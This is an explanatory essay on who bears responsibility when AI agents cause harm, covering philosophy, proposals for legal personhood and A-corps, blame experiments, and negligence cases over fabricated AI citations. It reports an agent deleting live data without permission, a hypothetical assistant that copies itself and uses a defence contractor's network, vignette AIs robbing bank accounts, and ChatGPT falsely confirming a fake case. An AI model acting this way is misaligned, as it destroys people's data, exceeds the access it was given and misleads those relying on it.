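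The comparison with companies shows that responsibility need not require a single human mind. But Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that it fails on what happens after blame is assigned, because a company acts through people. If a court fines a company, shareholders have a reason to watch its managers more closely. If its racist employees all give up their prejudices, its racist policies will soon go too. But if a racist programmer builds a system that approves mortgages and later gives up those prejudices, the system goes on discriminating until somebody changes it.

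Bhargava and Velasquez claim that anyone who thinks autonomous agents are responsible must argue for it directly, but they do not conclude that AI can never be responsible. They think a company has a better excuse than an autonomous agent in one respect, because a company cannot refuse what its members make it do, while an agent has no members. They go too far in saying that punishing an AI cannot hurt innocent people, since patients would have to wait if a court shut down an agent that schedules a clinic's appointments.

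List considers the possibility that a company can respond to moral reasons only because its human members can. He replies that a machine might do so by another mechanism. That is possible, but the hard part, finding such a mechanism, remains. A ferry company can reform after a disaster because people inside it feel ashamed, argue with each other and resign. An autonomous agent would need something else that leads it to reform.

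List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility or its legal representatives accept full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that requiring a moral machine is too onerous when there are other ways to check an AI's quality. For example, a hospital can measure how often a diagnostic system is wrong without deciding whether the system is a moral agent.

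### Blame that works without desert

People can have good reasons to act against an agent even if it deserves no blame. Bhargava and Velasquez distinguish judging that someone is blameworthy from holding them responsible, which adds a response such as resentment, a fine or imprisonment. They also note that criticising a device may lead its maker to improve it, but that criticising the device is not the same as holding it responsible.

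*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists four uses for sanctions against an agent: to deter others, to satisfy the desire for justice, to remove a faulty agent, and to reform it. Removal and reform don't depend on whether the agent deserves blame, just as a garage can take a car with bad brakes off the road without blaming the car.

Reform depends on correcting the right part. Leibo and colleagues observe that an agent may combine one company's model with a second company's training and a third's data. In the PocketOS case, retraining the model might have made it less likely to guess, but the token would still have allowed it to delete live data. Scolding the agent in the chat would not have retrained the model or restricted the token.

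Punishing an agent to satisfy people's desire for justice is more troubling, because victims who are content to see it shut down may stop asking who gave it access to their data. Still, if people want to punish somebody, a machine that feels nothing may be the least harmful scapegoat, and punishing it could spare some of the people Danaher worries about.

The strongest defense of deterrence is *How to Count AIs* (2026), in which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law should act on agents directly. They compare relying only on human liability to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage but could not punish the employee. Agents already adjust when something hinders their work, for instance by moving it off a slow computer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect a competent agent to avoid a fine that would take away resources it needs for its goal, whether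 or not it is conscious or feels fear.

A penalty can deter only harms the agent can foresee. The PocketOS agent apparently acted on a guess about what its command would do, and a fine cannot deter a deletion the agent does not expect. At most, it might give the agent a reason to check its guesses. The penalty must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. The law could easily punish the wrong agent in the same way when agents copy themselves, split up and disappear.

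### Personhood as a set of duties

Granting an agent legal personhood is one way to give the law a definite party to hold liable. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, under which the robots would have to make good any damage they caused.

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems, and they think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI really is a person. They think a society can confer some of these rights and responsibilities without the others, so an agent could be sued without having a vote or a right to welfare.

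Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. This doesn't require the ship to be conscious. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could take its funds or halt its software.

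One proposal for agents that have owners is based on Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for an enslaved person to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. The modern version would be registered capital or insurance attached to each agent.

Unlike an agent, a ship is worth a lot of money and cannot copy itself. Leibo and colleagues accept that a sanctioned agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as some business owners close an indebted company and open another. They suggest registering agents under identities that nobody can transfer. An agent that lost its registration would also lose access to AI models and trading partners. This could work for agents that need to do legitimate business, but it would do less about owners who are hiding on purpose, because they have no reason to register their agents.

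### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues offer a more detailed design. In their opening story, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use the connection.

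The story contains two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity means picking out the group of AIs that share a goal, so that a penalty affects whatever is pursuing that goal. The proposed solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. A public registry records the A-corp's human owners and the digital keys that prove its identity.
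2. The owner gives a private key to an AI manager, which can issue limited permissions to other AIs. One might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
3. Anyone dealing with an AI checks its credentials against the registry. A transaction outside its permissions fails.
4. The law treats every action taken with those credentials as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot escape a claim by saying that one of its AIs exceeded its authority.
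5. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and go to court. If it loses a case, it pays from its assets.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from the last step. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will lose their assets and disappear. But if an A-corp disappears because of the damage it did, some of its victims may never be paid.

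They also think the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public. Customers can refuse to do business with an unregistered agent, but that doesn't protect pedestrians from being hit by unregistered automated cars.

An A-corp would not have solved much at PocketOS, where everyone knew which agent had sent the command. The useful part would have been its limited permissions. If Railway had been required to check them, it could have rejected the deletion, but it could also do that without a new kind of legal person.

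### Whether legal standing shields owners

The main objection to all these proposals is that they would protect the people behind the agent. The roboticist Noel Sharkey said of the European proposal that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that state legislator Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability.

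List replies that a company's legal personhood does not excuse its directors, and that an agent's would not excuse the people who designed, authorised or operated it. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them, but they stress that owners would still be liable up to the value of their stake. Courts could reach an owner's other assets if the A-corp had too little capital, if the owner mixed its money with their own, or if it was a cover for fraud. The A-corp would not shield anyone who ordered the harm or carelessly built the system that caused it. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

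The protection the stake gives victims depends on its size. Suppose a business divides $1 million in assets equally among 1,000 A-corps, and one of them causes $200,000 of damage. The victim can collect $1,000, and the owner keeps the other $999,000 unless a court steps in. If the business had kept everything in one company, it could have paid in full.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their activity among many entities with little money in each. Requiring a minimum amount of capital for each one then does little good. Arbel and colleagues answer that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage splitting, and that splitting would make a business harder to run. They point out that AT&T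 has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would need staff and paperwork for each subsidiary, while an agent could handle much of that itself. Their better answer is that courts should be quick to hold owners liable when an A-corp has too little money, although each victim would then also have to show that the owner should be liable before being paid.

Zucca adds that many A-corps would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Capital rules for individual A-corps cannot easily fix this, because spreading risk across many entities works only if few of them fail together. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca says the developer bears only a small fraction of the resulting harm under current liability rules.

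Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject all AI personhood, including what they call "machine corporations". They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems operate in swarms. But they also recommend registration combined with human control. A victim can use a registry to find out whom to sue without the agent becoming a defendant.

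## How ordinary people blame humans and machines

People blame machines whether or not machines can deserve blame. Psychologists study this mainly with vignettes, short invented stories in which a human and a machine contribute to some harm. Participants read one online and rate how much each party is to blame. Some experiments find that people blame machines more than humans and others find the reverse, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what the stories describe and how the researchers ask about blame.

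### The Path Model of Blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, propose that people decide whom to blame by settling a series of questions in order:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did that person do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the reasons? Good reasons reduce the blame and bad ones increase it.
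5. If not, should the person have prevented it (obligation), and could the person have prevented it (capacity)?

They call this the Path Model because the answer to the third question determines which of two paths people follow. People don't ask what reasons a driver had for skidding on ice, but they may ask whether he should have slowed down. They can settle these questions quickly and without noticing.

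Crane did not mean to delete his company's data, so the case against him follows the second path. His critics claimed that he had an obligation to prevent the deletion. By saying he did not know what the token could do, he was denying that he had the capacity to prevent it.

Blame also differs from anger, which people can feel about the weather, and from the judgement that an act was wrong. People can call an act wrong without explaining why, but if they say that someone deserves blame, others expect reasons, because an accusation can damage the person accused. Malle and colleagues think this expectation keeps even private judgements of blame fairly honest.

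Other psychologists doubt that people assign blame in such an orderly way. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that people may go back and forth between judging blame and judging causation as they imagine how events could have gone differently. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to such models.

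The model describes how people blame other people. If they treat an AI system like the weather, they rule it out as a target of blame at the second question, and can only blame a human who had an obligation to prevent the harm and was able to do so. If they think the system acts intentionally, they can blame the system itself.

### Who chose the crime

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how blame depends on who makes the harmful choice. In their first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI was more of a cause of the losses (80 against 42) and better able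 to foresee them (68 against 38).

The difference in blame was 0.66 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as a medium to large effect. But participants disagreed a lot about how much to blame Brown. The standard deviation of his ratings was 35 points, so some people must have thought him nearly innocent while others blamed him heavily. Of the explanations participants gave for their answers, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm. These are roughly the things people should care about according to the Path Model, and they suggest that many participants thought the AI had made a choice.

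Carro and Lagnado then varied who made which decision and who else was involved. Between 52 and 82 people read each version, and the table gives the average blame.

| Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown sets a harmless goal; the AI chooses the crime | 50 | 74 | – |
| Brown orders the crime; the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 | – |
| Brown mentions his plans; the AI forms its own goal and chooses the crime | 49 | 73 | – |
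| The AI sets a harmless goal; Brown chooses the crime | 94 | 26 | – |
| The AI orders the crime; Brown carries it out | 87 | 57 | – |
| Brown sets a harmless goal and leaves; the developer has skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Brown orders the crime; the developer has ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown sets a harmless goal; the AI consists of a language model and a tool | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | – |

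When Brown ordered the crime, participants blamed him far more than the AI, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. The Path Model predicts this, because Brown now intends the theft and has no good reason for it. However, the wording probably exaggerated the reversal. The researchers described Brown as malicious in this version and wrote that the AI "took the initiative" in the version with the harmless goal, so participants were partly agreeing with what they had been told.

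The AI has still more independence in the third version. Brown only tells it that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and robs the bank. Participants blamed the AI no more than before and still rated Brown's blame at 49, although it is hard to see what he should have done differently.

Swapping the roles had a larger effect. In these versions, the AI gives the instructions and Brown does the hacking. Participants gave a blame rating of 94 to a human who chose the crime and 74 to an AI that chose it (a difference of 0.94 standard deviations). They gave 87 to a human who carried out an order to commit the crime, but only 47 to an AI that did so (1.51 standard deviations). The party giving the instructions also got more blame if it was human, whether the instruction was criminal or harmless.

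Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human. A man who receives a criminal order can refuse, so if he obeys, people assume he wanted the result. An AI that obeys may seem only to be doing what its user made it do. This explanation fits the data, but in the swapped stories the AI wants money to launch its own political campaign, and participants may have found this AI harder to take seriously than a man with the same goal.

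### Adding the developer

The user and the AI are rarely the only ones who could be blamed, so Carro and Lagnado added the developer. In one version, the developer skipped safety tests that could have predicted the failure. The user, Brown, asks for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works, although the developer expects users to supervise it continuously. Participants blamed the developer most, at 82.

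Brown's average was 13 points lower than in the version without a developer, and the AI's was 5 points lower. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer reduced judgements of the user but did not affect those of the AI. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the fall for Brown only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044) and a direct test found no reliable difference between the two falls.

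It is still surprising that Brown's rating fell, since he had also walked away from a system he was supposed to be watching. If participants had accepted the developer's demand for constant supervision, they should have blamed Brown more. Perhaps they thought a developer that skips its own tests has little standing to demand care from its users. The experiment cannot test this explanation, because it introduced the developer's failure and Brown's shopping trip at the same time.

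In the version where Brown orders the crime, the developer knows from its tests that the AI can plan attacks on banks and releases it anyway. Participants thought the developer could foresee the harm better than Brown could (81 versus 71), although Brown had asked for it. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* suggests why such knowledge matters. Participants in three experiments rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than ignorant people who had acted identically, because the participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable people could have prevented the outcome.

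In the same version, participants blamed Brown as much as ever, even though they thought the theft would probably have happened without him. When asked how likely the theft would have been without Brown, they gave an average answer of about 24 out of 100 if the story had no developer and 59 if it had the reckless developer, perhaps because they assumed that someone else would have given the order.

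Participants also blamed the user less when the scenario described the AI in more detail. In the last version in the table, a language model plans the theft and a separate tool carries it out. Brown does the same thing as before, but his blame fell from 50 to 28, even though participants could give each party as much blame as they liked. PocketOS involved a similar division, with Anthropic's model inside Cursor's agent. Someone who reads that "an AI" deleted the data may therefore blame Crane more than someone who reads how the agent was put together.

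Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study kept holding humans responsible for what an autonomous AI did. Carro and Lagnado think this counts against the idea of a responsibility gap, but that misses Matthias's point that nobody would deserve the blame. Danaher expected people to look for a culprit anyway, as the participants did.

### One mistake or two

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, if only one party chose to do wrong, participants blamed that party more, whether it was a human or an AI. If both parties played a part in the wrongdoing, participants blamed the human more. Earlier research on cars found a similar pattern.

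In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; later version in Nature Human Behaviour, 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, and the second driver watches and takes over if the main driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. For example, Tesla's Autopilot steers while a human watches.

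The first experiment had 786 American participants. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants gave the second driver an average of 84 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility when it was a machine, and 87 when it was a human. These scores combine the two measures, which participants rated similarly.

In other stories, the main driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. The human's blame score was 78 and the machine's was 53 when the human was steering, compared with 73 and 57 when the machine was steering. A second experiment with 779 people found the same pattern, and across the two experiments the human's score was between 11 and 24 points higher than the machine's.

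The difference arises because participants blamed a machine less when it was paired with a human than when it was paired with another machine. In the comparison cases, two machines that both made the mistake got about 68 each. Two human drivers who both made it got about 74 each, which is about as much blame as a human paired with a machine got. Low expectations of the machine do not explain this, because participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open.

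*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict this, because its participants blamed machines more. But it compared humans driving alone with machines driving alone. Each participant read several stories about crashes, either all with a human driver or all with an automated car. In the first experiment, 198 people read about simple or complex situations. The second, with 317 people, added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

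Participants blamed machines more than humans overall in both experiments, although the result for simple situations in the second was inconclusive. The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than the type of driver did. In the second experiment, blame averaged about 73 out of 100 for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in a novel one and 47 in a complex one. The Path Model predicts this pattern because a driver in a difficult situation has less capacity to avoid the crash.

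Franklin and colleagues could not explain the extra blame for machines. Participants thought the machines were more likely to make a mistake, so the extra blame does not seem to come from expecting machines to drive better. Participants may instead have held machines to a higher standard. Those who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

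The number of drivers explains part of the conflict between the two papers, because a machine driving alone cannot share the blame with a human who should have been watching. But it does not explain why a lone machine should get more blame than a lone human, and Awad and colleagues' second experiment did not find that it does. When a lone driver failed to swerve, blame averaged 76 for both the human and the machine. The extra blame for lone machines therefore seems small and may depend on the stories, while the drop in blame for a machine beside a human is larger and appeared in both experiments that tested for it.

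Blame may also depend on whether participants judge one party or both. Franklin and colleagues' participants judged only one kind of driver, while Awad and colleagues' participants rated both drivers of the same car. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a study of blame for authorities and their subordinates, points out that people who see both parties may compare them, while people who see only one may blame that party because no other target is available.

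### Advice and warnings

When a machine only advises a driver, the driver makes the final decision. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. An AI assistant is either active or inactive. When active, it advises the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel.

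Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100, so the differences look about twice as large as they would on a 100-point scale. When the car crashed, an active assistant lowered the driver's responsibility rating by 28 points (0.54 standard deviations) and raised the AI's by 47 (0.95). Participants still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants mostly described it as a tool, though they held it partly responsible.

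A follow-up with 194 people used a warning system without AI. Switching it on had no statistically reliable effect, and Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. The contrast is less clear, because the driver's average still changed by 17 points when the system was on, and the smaller experiment may have missed a modest effect.

Participants also gave the AI more credit than blame, rating an active assistant 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed. Longin and colleagues suggest that people think an adviser has more control when things go well. If so, a company could get considerable credit for its agent's successful advice while users take most of the blame for the failures.

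Carro and Lagnado's role swap supports the same conclusion. When the AI only told Brown to make money and Brown chose to rob a bank, participants rated the AI's blame at 26. They rated it at 57 when the AI explicitly ordered the crime, so an adviser does not always escape blame. The results do not settle how people judge doctors, whose profession has its own standards for when to follow advice.

### Dilemmas

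Some of the best-known experiments on blaming machines use moral dilemmas. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 195 Chinese undergraduates read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants gave an AI 44 out of 100 for blame and a railway worker 32, whether or not the trolley was diverted. A second group of 194 students read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They blamed an agent more for pushing him than for doing nothing, and it did not matter whether the agent was a human or an AI.

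Other researchers have found different patterns. Zhang and colleagues report that one group found people blamed a human much more for sacrificing one person than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for making the sacrifice. Another found no difference between humans and robots. Awad and colleagues also found no effect of who was driving in their third experiment, which gave 973 people a choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

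These results conflict partly because people disagree about what anyone should do in a dilemma. A participant who blames an AI for diverting the trolley may think that it chose wrongly, or that no machine should make such a choice. Almost everyone agrees, however, that an agent should not delete a customer's database without permission. Experiments on dilemmas therefore provide little evidence about how people blame agents for ordinary mistakes.

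### Seeing a mind in the machine

In the Path Model, people assigning blame consider whether someone acted intentionally, which only something with a mind can do. Psychologists distinguish two sides of the mind that people may see in a machine, agency (the ability to plan and make decisions) and experience (the ability to feel).

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when they see more of a mind in it. In the first of three experiments, 180 people read stories based on real events, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They then divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned only 8% to the AI, compared with 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share (with correlations of 0.36 for agency and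 0.39 for experience) and gave the company a smaller one.

People who want to blame an AI may start to think of it as a person, so a correlation cannot establish which came first. In the second experiment, Joo therefore gave some of the AIs a personality. One was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee and hiking and has a dog. Among 163 participants, adding a personality raised the AI's average blame from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, a small effect, and did not reduce blame for anyone else.

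The third experiment again asked people to divide 100% of the blame. 101 people read a story about a video app that shows violent cartoons to a small child, featuring either a plain AI or Tony, a fun-loving AI that plays the guitar. The AI's share was 6% when it was plain and 10% when it was Tony, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation and only just reached significance on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one.

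Joo interprets the company's smaller share as a sign of scapegoating, in which the AI takes blame that would otherwise have gone to the company. But when shares have to add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI means a smaller share for someone else. When participants could blame each party as much as they liked, the company's rating did not fall. A company that gives its agent a name and a friendly personality may therefore draw more blame to the agent without reducing its own, unless people have to divide the blame into percentages, as jurors may have to.

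The question format also helps to explain why Joo's AIs got so little blame when Carro and Lagnado's got 78 out of 100. Participants who gave the AI 78 could have given Brown 78 as well, so the rating is not a share of the blame. Carro and Lagnado's first experiment also offered nobody else to blame, while Joo's participants could choose the people who had built and sold the system.

Awad and colleagues suggest that people who blame a machine may be blaming the company behind it, or may blame the machine only in the sense that someone blames a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Carro and Lagnado's experiment with the developer is slight evidence against the first suggestion. If participants had blamed the AI as a stand-in for its maker, the AI's rating should have fallen sharply once they could blame the maker directly, but it fell by only 5 points.

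### From short stories to real accidents

Researchers tell participants in these experiments exactly what happened, but much of the argument after a real accident is about the facts. In Carro and Lagnado's story, investigators have confirmed that the AI chose to rob the bank by itself. At PocketOS, Crane and Railway still disagreed about the token after the data was restored, and nobody could establish why the agent had sent the command.

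In 2016, in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. Rumours soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, and press attention turned to him, though it later emerged that there was no evidence for the story. Awad and colleagues treat this reaction as a sign that their findings hold outside the laboratory, because people concentrated on the human when both he and the car had failed. But people who believed the rumour thought the driver had been far more careless than anyone in the vignettes. They might have blamed him just as heavily for watching a film if his co-driver had been human.

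Participants also have nothing at stake. Joo notes that people tend to blame an AI when doing so serves their own interests, but someone reading about a fictional bank has no interests to protect. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less…*, came a little closer to real work by having 31 people play 24 rounds of an air traffic control game with an AI teammate and then divide the blame for failures. Participants accepted more of the blame themselves when the teammate looked human and had a lower military rank than theirs. In Joo's stories, people blamed an AI more when it had human qualities. The sample was small and nobody was hurt, but the contrast suggests that people may judge a human-like machine differently when they have worked with it.

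The participants were mostly Americans and Britons who take online surveys, and Awad and colleagues collected their data in 2017, when few people had used anything like today's agents. They wondered whether people would still blame machines less once machines became more familiar. Ratings of blame also don't settle who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, treats that as a separate question.

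Finally, people who rate blame on a slider don't have to defend their ratings. Malle and colleagues expect people to give reasons when they blame someone in public, and others can challenge those reasons. Franklin and colleagues predict that discussion will magnify even a small tendency to blame machines, because they assume people adopt the view of the majority around them. If people instead ask one another what the machine's owner could have prevented, discussion might shift the blame back to a human.

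## What the law expects of the person who relies on an agent

A court hearing a negligence claim against a user has to decide what the user should have done instead, whereas participants in an experiment can blame the user without saying this. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In England and the United States, the injured person usually has to prove that the user owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, that this kind of harm was foreseeable, and that they suffered damage.

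### An unchecked dose of chlorine

Suppose the owner of a small hotel uses an agent to plan the week's maintenance. The agent looks up the size of the pool, reads the latest test results and works out how much chlorine to add, but its figure is ten times too high. The correct dose is on the label of the drum. The owner doesn't read the label and pours in the amount the agent gave. The next morning, the chlorine injures a guest's eyes while he is swimming.

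The guest can easily establish a duty, because a hotel must take reasonable care of the people who use its pool. Duty is harder to establish when the loss is purely financial. If the owner had posted the agent's investment tips online and a stranger had lost money by following them, she would probably have owed him no duty of care.

The owner breached her duty if a reasonable hotel owner would have compared the agent's figure with the label. This standard is objective, so her sincere trust in the agent does not help her.

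On causation, the guest has to show that he would not have been hurt if the owner had taken proper care. The comparison is with an owner who used the agent and read the label, not with one who had no agent. If the manufacturer had printed the same wrong dose on the label, reading it would have changed nothing, and the claim against her would fail even though she was careless.

Foreseeability limits her liability. Anyone who handles pool chlorine should know that too much of it can injure swimmers. But if lightning struck the guest on his way to the eye clinic, she would not have to pay for that injury, even though he would not have been there without her mistake.

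Last, there must be damage. A second guest who meant to swim that morning but overslept has no claim, though the owner was just as careless towards him. Liability in negligence therefore depends a good deal on moral luck. This is easier to defend in a system meant to compensate people for their losses than in one meant to measure how much blame somebody deserves.

### How courts judge reliance

In most cases like this one, the argument would be about breach. The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A person should take a precaution if

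B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Reading the label takes the hotel owner five minutes, which we can value at £2. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's doses would injure somebody, the label would reveal every such mistake, and an injury costs £20,000. Each unchecked dose then carries an expected loss of £20,000 ÷ 1,000 = £20, which is more than £2, so she should read the label. If the agent improved until only one dose in 100,000 was dangerous, the expected loss would fall to 20p and she would no longer have to check under the formula.

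Courts seldom have numbers like these, and many never mention the formula. But the formula shows how to weigh the stakes and the error rate against the burden of checking, and why ordinary negligence law does not require people to check everything an agent produces.

The relevant error rate is the one a reasonable user would know about. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found specialist legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do much better, but a lawyer who had read those figures could not have defended relying on such a tool without checking its answers.

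Warnings also change what a user ought to know. A notice that an agent can make mistakes gives her a reason to check its answers in general, though it does not identify which answer is wrong. A specific warning, such as a strong smell of chlorine when she opens the door to the pool, gives her a reason to check this dose.

Finally, courts treat common practice in the same line of work as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Hand, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A firm that never checks its agents therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors don't either.

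### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best evidence of how judges treat unchecked AI output comes from cases in which lawyers cited decisions that did not exist. Most of these lawyers faced sanctions for breaching their duties to the court, not negligence claims, but judges still had to decide how much checking was enough.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a "super search engine". It invented the cases he asked for. Schwartz looked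 for the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, could not find it, and cited it anyway. Peter LoDuca, a colleague who had worked with him for more than 25 years, read the filing for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases.

Judge Kevin Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. But a federal rule requires lawyers to make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before they file a legal argument. Looking up a case took little effort, and Schwartz admitted knowing about free websites where he could do it. He had also searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, which was a specific warning that the case might not exist.

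*Mata* is weaker evidence than its fame suggests of how courts punish careless reliance alone, because Schwartz and LoDuca made things much worse after the filing. Two weeks after it, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. When the court ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and neither admitted where the cases came from until late May. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up early. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

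### *Ayinde* and the duty to check

The English High Court gave a fuller statement of the duty in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, the barrister Sarah Forey cited five invented cases for a man seeking housing from the council. She denied using AI. The court thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. In the second, the businessman Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from two banking companies. His side relied on 45 citations, and 18 of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was dealing with the case. His solicitor had copied the citations from research Al-Haroun had done himself, partly with AI.

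The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. This duty covers advice to clients as well as documents for a court, and it extends to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they must answer for a trainee's work. The judges added that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure lawyers make these checks, since published guidance had not been enough.

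By then, ignorance was a poor excuse. Regulators and professional bodies had been warning English lawyers since 2023, and the Bar Council had told barristers that they might face negligence claims.

The first case also came close to an ordinary negligence claim. An English court can make a lawyer pay "wasted costs" if the lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused someone unnecessary expense and an order would be just. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre that instructed her to pay Haringey council £2,000 each. The council had incurred expense in searching for the five invented cases and asking for an explanation. Those cases had little to do with how the dispute ended, because the council had already housed the man by the time of that hearing.

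A client who sues their own lawyer has a harder time proving causation. In June 2026 a Michigan appeal court refused a new trial to a patient who had sued a hospital, and ordered the patient's lawyer to pay damages and expenses for relying on invented precedents (Bloomberg Law, *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court*, 2026). To win a negligence claim against the lawyer, a client in that position would generally have to show that competent research would have won the original case. If no real precedent supported the argument, the lawyer was careless but may not have caused the client to lose.

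### Why the duty stays with the lawyer

A lawyer who cites a case tells the court that the case exists. In December 2025 a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the judges held him responsible for the brief's contents because he had signed it, whether or not he had used AI. If the duty passed to the tool, the court would have nobody to question or discipline, and the lawyer would have much less reason to check the tool's output.

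Neither asking the tool to check itself nor buying a specialist product satisfies the duty. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT answered that the case "does indeed exist". In *Farris*, an American appeal, a lawyer had used a tool from a leading legal publisher. The judges warned that the risk remains even with trusted suppliers, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

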